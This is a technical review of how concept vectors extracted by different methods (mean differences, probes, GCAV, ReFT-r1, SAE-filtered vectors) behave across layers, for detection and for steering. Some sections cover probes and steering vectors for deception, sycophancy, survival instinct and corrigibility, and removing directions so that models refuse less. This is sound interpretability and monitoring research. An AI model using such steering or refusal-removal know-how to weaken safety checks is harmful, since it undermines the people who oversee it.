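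In the same ResNet-50 experiments, the standard deviation of scores across repeated runs averaged 0.047 for mean differences and 0.134 for SVMs. Mean differences therefore gave more reproducible scores at each layer but agreed less between layers. Aslam and colleagues suggest that mean differences may be worse concept vectors for a task as complex as ImageNet. Noise may also make SVMs look more consistent between layers than they are. If the sign of a vector's effect varied randomly between runs, the average score would be near 0.5 at both layers, and the agreement would be close to 1.

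In DenseNet-121, a network in which each layer adds channels to those from earlier layers, two neighbouring layers gave clearly different results. On photographs of faces, the mean differences from the second-to-last dense layer had an agreement of 0.999 with the penultimate layer, while those from the last dense layer had an agreement of only 0.200. The scores of these two layers must therefore differ by at least 0.80 on average (own calculation). This may be because each dense layer produces only a small set of new channels, and neighbouring layers can contain quite different information.

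### Training the layers to agree

*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), short for "global concept activation vector", trains the vectors from different layers to agree rather than changing how each vector is extracted. The method starts with ordinary CAVs, trained separately at each layer on 50 concept images and ten sets of random images, and processes them in three stages.

The first stage gives the CAVs a common size. For each layer, an autoencoder learns to compress a CAV into a shorter list of numbers, called an embedding, and to reconstruct the CAV from it. The reconstruction loss is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the original CAV and its reconstruction. Embeddings have 4,096 numbers for GoogLeNet and MobileNetV2, and 2,048 for ResNet50V2.

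In the second stage, another small network moves embeddings of the same concept from different layers closer together, and moves them away from embeddings of random CAVs. This is called contrastive learning. For an embedding $z$, a matching embedding $z^+$ from another layer and random embeddings $z_j^-$, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{\cos(z,z^+)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(z,z^+)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{\cos(z,z_j^-)/\tau}}$$

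where $\tau$ controls how strongly small differences in similarity count. A second term penalises changing an embedding too much, since the contrastive loss alone could discard information about the concept.

The third stage combines the aligned embeddings. An attention mechanism, which learns how the layers' embeddings should influence one another, processes them before their average becomes the global vector. The decoder from each layer's autoencoder then turns this global vector back into a CAV for that layer. The method therefore still uses a different direction at each layer, but all of these directions come from one embedding. The loss in this stage is

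$$3\,\mathrm{Var}(s_1,\dots,s_L) + (1 - \cos)$$

where $s_l$ is the TCAV score of the decoded vector at layer $l$. The cosine compares this vector with the one decoded from the layer's own aligned embedding. Because a TCAV score is a count and has no useful gradient, He and colleagues use a smooth approximation to train it.

The standard deviation of the scores across layers fell in all 27 cases tested, which covered nine combinations of concept and class in each of three networks. For the class "zebra" in GoogLeNet, it fell from 0.218 to 0.019 for "dotted" and from 0.185 to 0.042 for "striped". The average scores fell too, from 0.463 to 0.373 for "dotted" and from 0.783 to 0.699 for "striped", so stripes still appeared much more important than dots.

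These reductions don't show that the new vectors represent the concepts better, because the training loss includes the variance of the TCAV scores, which is the square of the standard deviation used in the evaluation. Meaningless vectors could also have a low standard deviation. For example, if half the images respond positively to a vector at every layer, the variance is zero. When He and colleagues removed the loss terms that preserve the original vectors, the scores collapsed to about 0.5 at all layers.

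Their other experiments show how strongly the improvement depends on the variance term. All numbers in the table are for "striped" and "zebra" in GoogLeNet.

| Method | Mean score | Standard deviation across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate CAVs | 0.783 | 0.185 |
| GCAV, variance weighted 3:1 | 0.699 | 0.042 |
| GCAV, variance weighted 1:1 | 0.841 | 0.172 |
| GCAV, variance weighted 1:3 | 0.820 | 0.192 |
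| GCAV without alignment | 0.844 | 0.134 |
| GCAV without fusion | 0.672 | 0.220 |

With equal weights, GCAV is barely more consistent than separate CAVs, and with a low weight on variance it is slightly less consistent. Alignment without the final stage also makes the scores vary more. Bringing the embeddings closer together is therefore not enough to give the vectors similar effects. Most of the agreement appears only when training optimises for it directly and with a high weight.

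Two layers can have equal TCAV scores even when the effects on individual images differ. If the effect is positive for 60 out of 100 zebra photographs at each layer, both scores are 0.6. But the two groups of 60 may share as few as 20 photographs. The sign of the effect would then differ between the layers for the other 80, although the variance of the scores is zero (own example).

Perfect agreement is also possible without training. One can take any vector at an early layer, even a random one, and calculate its transformed version $J(a)v_1$ for each image at every later layer. By the chain rule, the TCAV scores are then the same at all these layers (own derivation). Agreement between layers therefore can't show that the original vector represented the right concept.

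Some results suggest that GCAV removes useful information. For the class "honeycomb" in MobileNetV2, separate CAVs gave average scores of 0.572 for "honeycombed" and 0.474 for "stratified" (layered). GCAV gave 0.511 and 0.508, almost eliminating the difference between the relevant and irrelevant concepts. GCAV also does not consistently lower the scores of irrelevant concepts. He and colleagues describe "zigzagged" as irrelevant to zebras, but GCAV lowered its average score only in GoogLeNet and raised it slightly in the other two networks.

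One of their measures of stability, the range ratio, also appears to contain an error. They define it as the highest score minus the lowest, divided by the highest, which can't exceed 1 for TCAV scores. Yet several reported values exceed 1, including 1.576 for "dotted" with separate CAVs.

He and colleagues offer two further kinds of evidence. The first is a set of maps showing which parts of an image activate a concept. For "striped", the maps from separate CAVs also highlighted sky and other surroundings, while those from GCAV focused more on the zebra's body. The paper reports similar improvements for cobwebs and honeycombs. These maps are more informative than the variance, because the training loss doesn't reward correct locations. But there are only a few examples, and measuring how much the maps overlap with marked outlines of the objects would give stronger evidence.

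The second is an adversarial attack, which makes small changes to the images to mislead the method. He et al. altered the "dotted" images so that their activations at one layer of GoogLeNet resembled those of "striped" images. At that layer, the TCAV score of "dotted" for zebras rose from 0.52 to 0.96 with a separate CAV, but only from 0.38 to 0.49 with GCAV. Averaged across layers, the score rose from 0.46 to 0.75 with separate CAVs and from 0.37 to 0.53 with GCAV.

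GCAV was more resistant in this one case, but this may be partly because its training discourages large differences in scores. A method that always returned 0.5 would resist the attack completely, but it would be useless. The Elements dataset would allow a better test, because its class definitions show which concepts should matter. If GCAV gave high scores to those concepts and not to others, including for classes left out of its training, its agreement across layers would be more convincing.

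## Side-by-side tests of the methods in language models

Several studies have used different methods to extract vectors from the same model and data, then compared how well the vectors work. Most were designed to find the best detector or steering vector, not to measure stability, but they show how much the method matters at a single layer. Some also show whether the ranking of methods changes with depth.

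### Gender vectors in GPT-J

In an early comparison on GPT-J, Fabien extracted gender vectors separately at five layers and used the swap between paired sentences as the main test. The training sentences followed five patterns, such as "She took" followed by "her", and the probes treated the activation at every word as a separate example. Some of the eleven test patterns were much harder. The model has to connect the pronoun with a stereotype about pink and blue to continue "Her favorite color is", and it has to guess the pronoun from the activity to continue "Arden loves to dance, but".

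Causal Direction Extraction (CDE) did slightly better than RLACE, which looks for a direction whose removal stops linear classifiers from detecting the concept. Ordinary probes did far worse, almost as poorly as the difference between the model's output vectors for "she" and "he", which needs no training sentences. CDE and RLACE also worked on the harder sentences. Although all the training sentences were English, CDE worked well on French sentences, and RLACE worked to some extent.

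CDE's lead on the swap test is unsurprising because it was trained to optimise that score. But it also led when Fabien removed each direction from the activations, which it was not trained for, and it was much faster.

This comparison left out the mean difference. In principle, RLACE with a single direction can succeed only by finding the mean-difference direction, so its good results suggest that the mean difference might have done about as well. In a later note that supports this, Fabien reported that removing the mean difference worked reasonably well on the web text with automatically swapped pronouns, where CDE did badly. So did LEACE, which uses the covariance of the activations to erase a concept from them. CDE may have done worse because most words in web text don't depend on anyone's gender, so the swap gives it little to learn from, whereas a mean difference uses every pair whether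 or not the swap affects the next word. Fabien also reported that removing the gender direction did not consistently reduce bias on standard tests, and became less enthusiastic about CDE.

The ranking of the methods depended on the model and the layer. Probes did better in GPT-2 XL than in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, the direction in which a small step most increases "she" over "he" performed nearly as well as RLACE. In GPT-J, the difference between the output vectors passed simple gender tests at the last layer but failed in the middle of the network. A vector for prompts full of false statements worked on new examples only when it came from the middle layers.

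### Good detectors and good steering vectors

An informal 2023 study of Llama 2 7B Chat tested more methods at more layers. Its training data contained about 13,700 pairs of sentences describing two situations, one more pleasant than the other, such as forgetting a mask on a visit to a pet store or to a nursing home. The researchers extracted vectors for pleasantness, or "utility", from half of these pairs and tested them on about 4,800 separate pairs.

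Logistic regression classified the test pairs best, with an accuracy of about 83%. The direction found by subtracting the activation for the word "Hate" from the activation for "Love" reached about 78% without any training pairs. Random directions reached about 60% in later layers, partly because the researchers pointed every direction towards higher utility. Choosing the better sign of a random direction raises its average accuracy above 50%.

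To test steering, the researchers added and subtracted each vector while the model continued 500 unfinished sentences. A separate classifier judged which continuation was more positive. Most methods produced usable vectors, which worked best in the middle layers. In later layers, logistic regression steered much worse than the other methods, although it was the best at classification. The ranking of the methods therefore depended on the task and, for steering, also on the layer.

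Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, repeated this kind of comparison with 500 concepts, using two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each concept had 144 training examples. They compared the mean difference and a linear probe with two vectors optimised through the later layers. One of these, the supervised steering vector, simply makes responses that contain the concept more likely. The other, ReFT-r1, serves as a detector and a steering vector at once. During training, it changes the activation $h_i$ at each token to

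$$h_i + \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \max(0,\, h_j \cdot w)\right) w$$

where the sum covers the $k$ tokens with the highest scores along $w$. The more strongly the text already expresses the concept, the larger the push. Training makes responses with the concept more likely and penalises the scores of all other tokens.

Wu and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero. Each cell of the table gives detection first and steering second.

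| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.948 / 0.297 | 0.946 / 0.178 | 0.955 / 0.322 | 0.921 / 0.158 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 / 0.095 | 0.946 / 0.091 | 0.933 / 0.108 | 0.942 / 0.099 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.952 / 0.633 | 0.965 / 0.509 | 0.966 / 0.630 | 0.869 / 0.401 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.934 / 0.072 | 0.950 / 0.001 | 0.910 / 0.024 | 0.854 / 0.008 |

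The first three methods have average concept-detection scores of 0.942, 0.940 and 0.938, and the differences are not statistically significant. Their average steering scores are 0.239, 0.098 and 0.543, respectively. Instructing the model to include the concept has an average steering score of 0.894.

Vectors that detect concepts better can steer slightly worse. Wu and colleagues also steered with vectors from sparse autoencoders. Choosing the vector that best detected each concept in the training data, instead of relying on published labels, raised average detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but lowered the steering score from 0.165 to 0.157.

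Detection scores are also a poor guide to which layer to steer. Between layers 10 and 20 of the smaller model, the mean difference's detection score hardly changed, but its steering score fell by 40%. In the larger model, its steering score fell by 51% between layers 20 and 31. ReFT-r1's steering score fell by 20% and 36%, while the probe steered poorly at all these layers. The mean difference's steering score was about 3 times the probe's at the earlier layers but only 2.0 and 1.6 times at the later ones (own calculation).

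The detection task is fairly easy, since a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914. In the training data, GPT-4o mini wrote the responses with the concept, and the Gemma model under study wrote those without it. A mean difference computed from these examples may therefore partly capture the change from Gemma's style to GPT-4o mini's, which is unrelated to the concept. All concepts use the same negative examples, so all 500 vectors may share this style component.

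Comparing one probe with one mean difference doesn't show whether a vector between the two would work better. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) varied the ridge probe's penalty in 13 steps, which gradually moves its vector from a discriminant to the mean difference. They tested vectors for truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, using a layer slightly before the middle of each model.

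They express the penalty as a multiple of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per dimension. This average is about 0.01 in the Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in the Gemma model, so the same raw penalty could produce almost exactly the mean difference in one model and a barely penalised probe in the other.

Detection was best with a penalty close to $\tau$, where AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering was strongest with penalties between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$, which give vectors much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the probe with a penalty of $\tau$ had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect, and no vector in the family clearly beat the mean difference.

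Sentiment looked like an exception when Sadeghi and Becker extracted the vectors from one kind of text and steered on another. The best detector steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate vector had 27% to 56% more effect. When they matched the texts, the extra effect disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The best compromise between a probe and a mean difference can therefore depend on a mismatch between texts rather than on how the network represents sentiment.

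The separation between detection and steering barely depended on the layer. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the test at ten depths in each model, and in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the penalties best for steering were at least as close to the mean difference as those best for detection. The relationship between the two methods was stable, but this doesn't show that either vector kept its direction across layers. The sizes of the effects varied more, since whether an intermediate vector beat the mean difference depended on the layer.

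Sadeghi and Becker's mean difference was a much weaker detector than Wu and colleagues' in Gemma-2, possibly because their data differed. Wu and colleagues scored every token of texts that mostly used the concept openly, whereas Sadeghi and Becker read one activation at the end of an answer or review. If these final activations vary mostly for reasons unrelated to the concept, a probe gains more from accounting for that variation.

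### Safety behaviours and the choice of tokens

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared mean differences with logistic regression in Llama 3.1 8B for deception, sycophancy and awareness that a situation is high-stakes. They also varied how the methods combine the tokens of a text, by taking the last token, averaging over tokens, or training an attention mechanism to learn which tokens matter. They used the five resulting probes for detection and three of the vectors for steering.

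To measure steering, the researchers added the vector to the model's activations on a transcript without the behaviour. They then asked the model whether the behaviour was present and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". A readout of 1 means the answer shifted as far as it would for a transcript that contains the behaviour. The table shows detection (AUROC) and the readout at the highest steering strength. The first two behaviours were tested on texts unlike the training data, and sycophancy on arithmetic questions.

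| Vector | Deception | High stakes | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, averaged tokens | 0.654 / 0.35 | 0.737 / 1.34 | 0.802 / 0.40 |
| Logistic regression, averaged tokens | 0.706 / 0.04 | 0.774 / 0.32 | 0.825 / near 0 |
| Logistic regression, learned attention | 0.657 / 0.21 | 0.755 / 0.68 | 0.861 / 0.77 |

Bajwa and Poesio conclude that for deception and high stakes, logistic regression detects best and the mean difference steers best, but that the pattern reverses for sycophancy. The reversal depends on which tokens the vectors come from. When both vectors come from averaged tokens, logistic regression detects better and the mean difference has the larger readout for all three behaviours. The reversal appears because the best sycophancy detector, with an AUROC of 0.879, was a mean difference from the last token, and the best steering vector for sycophancy came from learned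 attention.

The researchers suspect that averaging across tokens dilutes the signal, because a sycophantic reply differs from a candid one mostly in its last content word, while the last token and the attention mechanism preserve it. They did not test steering with the last-token mean difference, which would show whether the reversal has anything to do with the extraction method.

Changing the model's judgement did not reliably change what it wrote. In the high-stakes test, the mean difference moved the readout by more than the gap between the two kinds of transcript. But when the model wrote its own replies, another language model's rating of how seriously they treated the situation rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 out of 10.

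For sycophancy, the effect appeared at only one strength. With the mean difference at strength 0.5, the rating for sycophantic replies was 1.12. At strength 1 it rose to 9.42, although the replies became much less coherent and the readout moved in the wrong direction. At strength 2 the text was incoherent and the rating fell back to 1. Someone who tested only strengths 0.5 and 2 would have concluded that the vector has no effect. Each rating averages only 24 replies, but an eight-point rise is far too large to be sampling noise.

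### Removing a concept

The utility study also tested deleting the part of every activation along a vector, then training a new classifier to measure how much information about utility remained. Removing the logistic regression vector or the "Love" minus "Hate" vector made no noticeable difference, but removing the mean difference worked well at reducing that information.

Geometry explains much of this result. If a vector has a cosine of $c$ with the mean difference, removing it leaves a fraction $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ of the mean difference's length. When $c$ is 0.3, 95% of the length remains, and a new classifier can use it (own derivation). Removing the mean difference itself leaves a linear classifier no better than guessing on the same data.

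A classifier trained on the other half of the training pairs still did better than guessing. When the researchers used the same half for both steps, accuracy fell to about 50%. The two halves therefore cannot have had identical mean differences, even with thousands of pairs in each.

A test based on behaviour gave less consistent results. *A necessity check for linear safety probes*, an independent experiment on refusal and sycophancy, measured whether removing a vector makes the model refuse or flatter less often. In Llama 3, removing either the mean difference or the logistic regression vector reduced refusals, but only removing the mean difference reduced sycophancy. In Gemma 2, removing the logistic regression vector reduced refusals, while removing the mean difference raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points.

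The proposed explanation is that a mean difference can lie mostly along a direction in which examples of the same class also vary a lot, such as formality or sentence length. To test this, the author removed the direction of greatest within-class variation from the activations and recomputed the mean difference. In Gemma 2, the new vector had a cosine of 0.54 with the old one, and removing the new vector lowered the refusal rate by 17 points.

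A cosine of 0.54 means that 71% of the mean difference's squared length lay along that one direction. In Mistral 7B, where the cosine was 0.12, the share was nearly 99% (own calculation). For sycophancy in Llama 3, the cosine was 1.00, so the correction changed nothing.

The author proposes using the corrected vector whenever this cosine is below 0.80, and reports that the rule gave the right answer in all 22 cases tested, but chose the threshold from those same cases. The author also describes every vector as a good detector, with an AUROC of at least 0.91, although the results give 0.49 for the mean difference in Mistral. The experiment does show that the utility study's clear ranking for removal does not extend to every model and behaviour.

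The two kinds of test also measure different things. Removing the mean difference at a layer prevents a linear classifier from finding the concept there, but the model may still behave as before if later layers use nonlinear information or rebuild what was removed. A model may also stop refusing harmful requests even though a classifier can still detect that they are harmful.

### Different vectors with similar scores

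At layer 15 of Llama 2, most of the vectors in the utility study had high cosine similarity with one another, but the logistic regression vector had low similarity to all the others. Yet its accuracy was only about five percentage points higher than that of the "Love" minus "Hate" vector.

For refusal, *Exploring the multi dimensional refusal subspace* reports cosines as low as 0.3 between mean differences and probes. This figure is hard to interpret because probes trained from different random seeds also pointed in different directions. A fully trained probe with an L2 penalty has only one solution for a given dataset, so these probes either had no such penalty or stopped before reaching the minimum. The first dataset had only about 120 examples, mostly about cybersecurity, and the author later blamed much of the disagreement on the data.

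Two vectors with a low cosine can give nearly identical detection scores if they differ only where the activations hardly vary. Suppose the first two entries of an activation are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. The vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 3)$ have a cosine of 0.32, but their scores on the same activations have a correlation of 0.9996. Steering with the second vector, however, moves the second entry by 300 of its standard deviations, far outside its normal range (own example).

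This is one way a probe can detect a concept as well as a mean difference does and still be a poor steering vector. It also means that a low cosine between probes at neighbouring layers may make no difference to a monitor but a large difference to steering.

Vectors can also have similar steering effects even when they differ in how well they detect a concept. Sadeghi and Becker extracted vectors for "unknown", meaning that the model cannot produce a correct answer, and used them to make Llama, Qwen and Gemma admit ignorance more often. On questions where the models had given uncertain wrong answers, the mean difference raised the share of admissions by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points, respectively. The vector that detected the concept best raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points, so the effects were nearly the same in Qwen and Gemma.

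Bajwa and Poesio plot the cosines between their five probe vectors for each behaviour at the layer where they measured detection. For high stakes and sycophancy, however, they steered about ten layers earlier, with vectors extracted there. The cosines for these two behaviours therefore do not describe the vectors they steered with.

### Removing noise before extraction

If irrelevant features of the examples make vectors less reliable, filtering those features out of the activations should help. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this at layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*. They kept only the autoencoder's error and the $k$ of its 131,072 dictionary vectors whose average use differed most between the two groups of examples. They then computed a probe or a mean difference from the filtered activations.

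For a mean difference, this is the same as subtracting the dropped part afterwards:

$$d' = d - \sum_{j\ \text{dropped}} (\bar a_j^+ - \bar a_j^-)\, u_j$$

where $u_j$ is a dictionary vector and $\bar a_j^{\pm}$ is its average strength in each group (own derivation). Each dropped term is small by construction, although more than 100,000 of them could add up. A probe can change in a second way, because filtering also removes within-class scatter.

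The table shows the percentage-point increase in the share of 50 test prompts on which the model behaved as intended. For the filtered vectors, the first number is the average over four values of $k$ and the number in brackets is the best of the four (own calculation).

| Concept | Probe | Filtered probe | Mean difference | Filtered mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 24 | 8 (12) | 38 | 40.5 (46) |
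| Refusal | 32 | 32 (34) | 34 | 29 (32) |
| Sycophancy | 16 | 18 (20) | 16 | 22.5 (26) |
| Survival instinct | 10 | 6 (16) | 14 | 19 (22) |
| Myopic reward | 8 | 11 (16) | 2 | 6 (10) |
| Corrigibility | 14 | 9.5 (12) | 14 | 13.5 (18) |
| Average | 17.3 | 14.1 (18.3) | 19.7 | 21.8 (25.7) |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that filtering generally improves both methods, but they compare the best of four filtered vectors with a single unfiltered one. Averaged over the four settings, filtering lowered the probe's success rate and raised that of the mean difference by about two points. With 50 prompts, each prompt accounts for two points, and the standard error of a typical entry is five to seven points (own calculation). The filtered probe's score for survival instinct went from 2 to 16 and back to 2 as $k$ increased, which looks more like noise than an effect of filtering.

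A further experiment supports their explanation better. When they amplified the dropped features before computing mean differences, steering usually became less successful. So the irrelevant features can harm steering, though it remains uncertain how much removing them at their normal strength helps.

The unfiltered columns also compare probes directly with mean differences. The two differ by more than six points only for AI coordination, which concerns a model's willingness to cooperate with other AI systems. The large gap in steering that Wu and colleagues found in Gemma-2 is therefore not universal, although a test of six concepts with 50 prompts each could easily miss a moderate gap.

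### Whether each method had a fair chance

The choice of layer, the length of the vectors or the amount of tuning can favour one method in a comparison. The studies made these choices quite differently.

| Comparison | Layers | Strength of steering | Possible advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabien | Five, the same for all methods | None to choose, since the swap sets it | CDE, which trains on the main test |
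| Utility study | All for classification, some for steering | Equal length for all vectors | None obvious |
| Wu and colleagues | Two per model, the same for all methods | Best of 14 for each method and concept | ReFT-r1, whose training includes steering |
| Zhao and colleagues | One per model | An adjustable multiplier | Filtered vectors, with four attempts each |
| Bajwa and Poesio | Chosen with the mean difference | Equal distance between classes along each vector | Mean difference, as they acknowledge |
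| Sadeghi and Becker | One per model fixed in advance, then ten depths | Equal side effect on unrelated text | Small, since results held at other strengths |

The rule for setting steering strength can change the result considerably. Suppose that only movement along the mean difference $d$ affects behaviour, an assumption Sadeghi and Becker used to predict correctly where steering works best. If a probe's vector has a cosine of $c$ with $d$ and the same length, it has $c$ times the effect of $d$.

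Bajwa and Poesio instead scale each vector so that a strength of 1 covers the distance between the two class averages. For a probe, this distance can only be measured along the probe's own vector, where it is $c\|d\|$. The scaled probe vector is therefore shorter than the mean difference as well as less well aligned with it, and its effect is $c^2$ times that of the mean difference. With a cosine $c$ of 0.3, the same probe would have 30% of the mean difference's effect in the utility study and 9% under Bajwa and Poesio's rule (own derivation). This rule may explain some of the weakness of logistic regression in their steering results.

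Wu and colleagues set the steering strength to a chosen factor times the highest score that any test example reaches along the vector. A probe avoids directions with a lot of scatter, so its highest scores may be lower and the same 14 factors may produce smaller pushes. Choosing the best factor separately for each method corrects for this only if the best strength lies within the tested range. The supervised steering vector may have had a similar problem, because it was trained to be added at its own length but the test multiplied it by some other number. That could explain why it came last at steering even though it was trained only for that task.

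The comparison at equal side effects avoids most of these difficulties. Sadeghi and Becker measured how much each vector changed the model's predictions on 200 unrelated sentences, then compared the vectors at strengths that made this change equal. They point out that vectors with equal effects on unrelated text can still differ in how much they disrupt the task.

A probe's regularisation penalty also needs to work the same way across layers. Bajwa and Poesio used one penalty throughout but standardised the activations first, so changes in their overall size could not alter its effect. They trained each attention probe from three random seeds and steered with the average vector, so the steering results do not show how well the three vectors agreed.

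None of these comparisons computes a probe, a mean difference and a gradient-optimised vector at every layer on the same data with repeated starts. Wu and colleagues test all three methods, but at layers ten or eleven apart. The utility study covers every layer, and Sadeghi and Becker cover ten depths, but neither includes a vector optimised through the later layers. The rankings therefore show which method tends to work best at a given depth, but not which method's vector changes least from one layer to the next.

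Sadeghi and Becker's experiments on different models suggest a way to fill part of this gap. They fitted a linear map between two models' activations on neutral text, then used it to carry vectors from one model to the other. Mean differences and probes need different rules, the same ones that describe how each changes through a linear layer. A carried probe kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's advantage over guessing, and a carried mean difference had 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the target model's own mean difference. Some of the loss may come from the maps, which fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text.

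A researcher could fit the same kind of linear map between layers 9 and 10 of one model. If a vector from layer 9 worked at layer 10 only after the map transformed it, the network would have changed the concept's coordinates but kept the information. If the transformed vector failed while a vector extracted at layer 10 succeeded, the change between the layers would go beyond what a linear map can describe. This conclusion requires that two vectors extracted separately at layer 10 work equally well.
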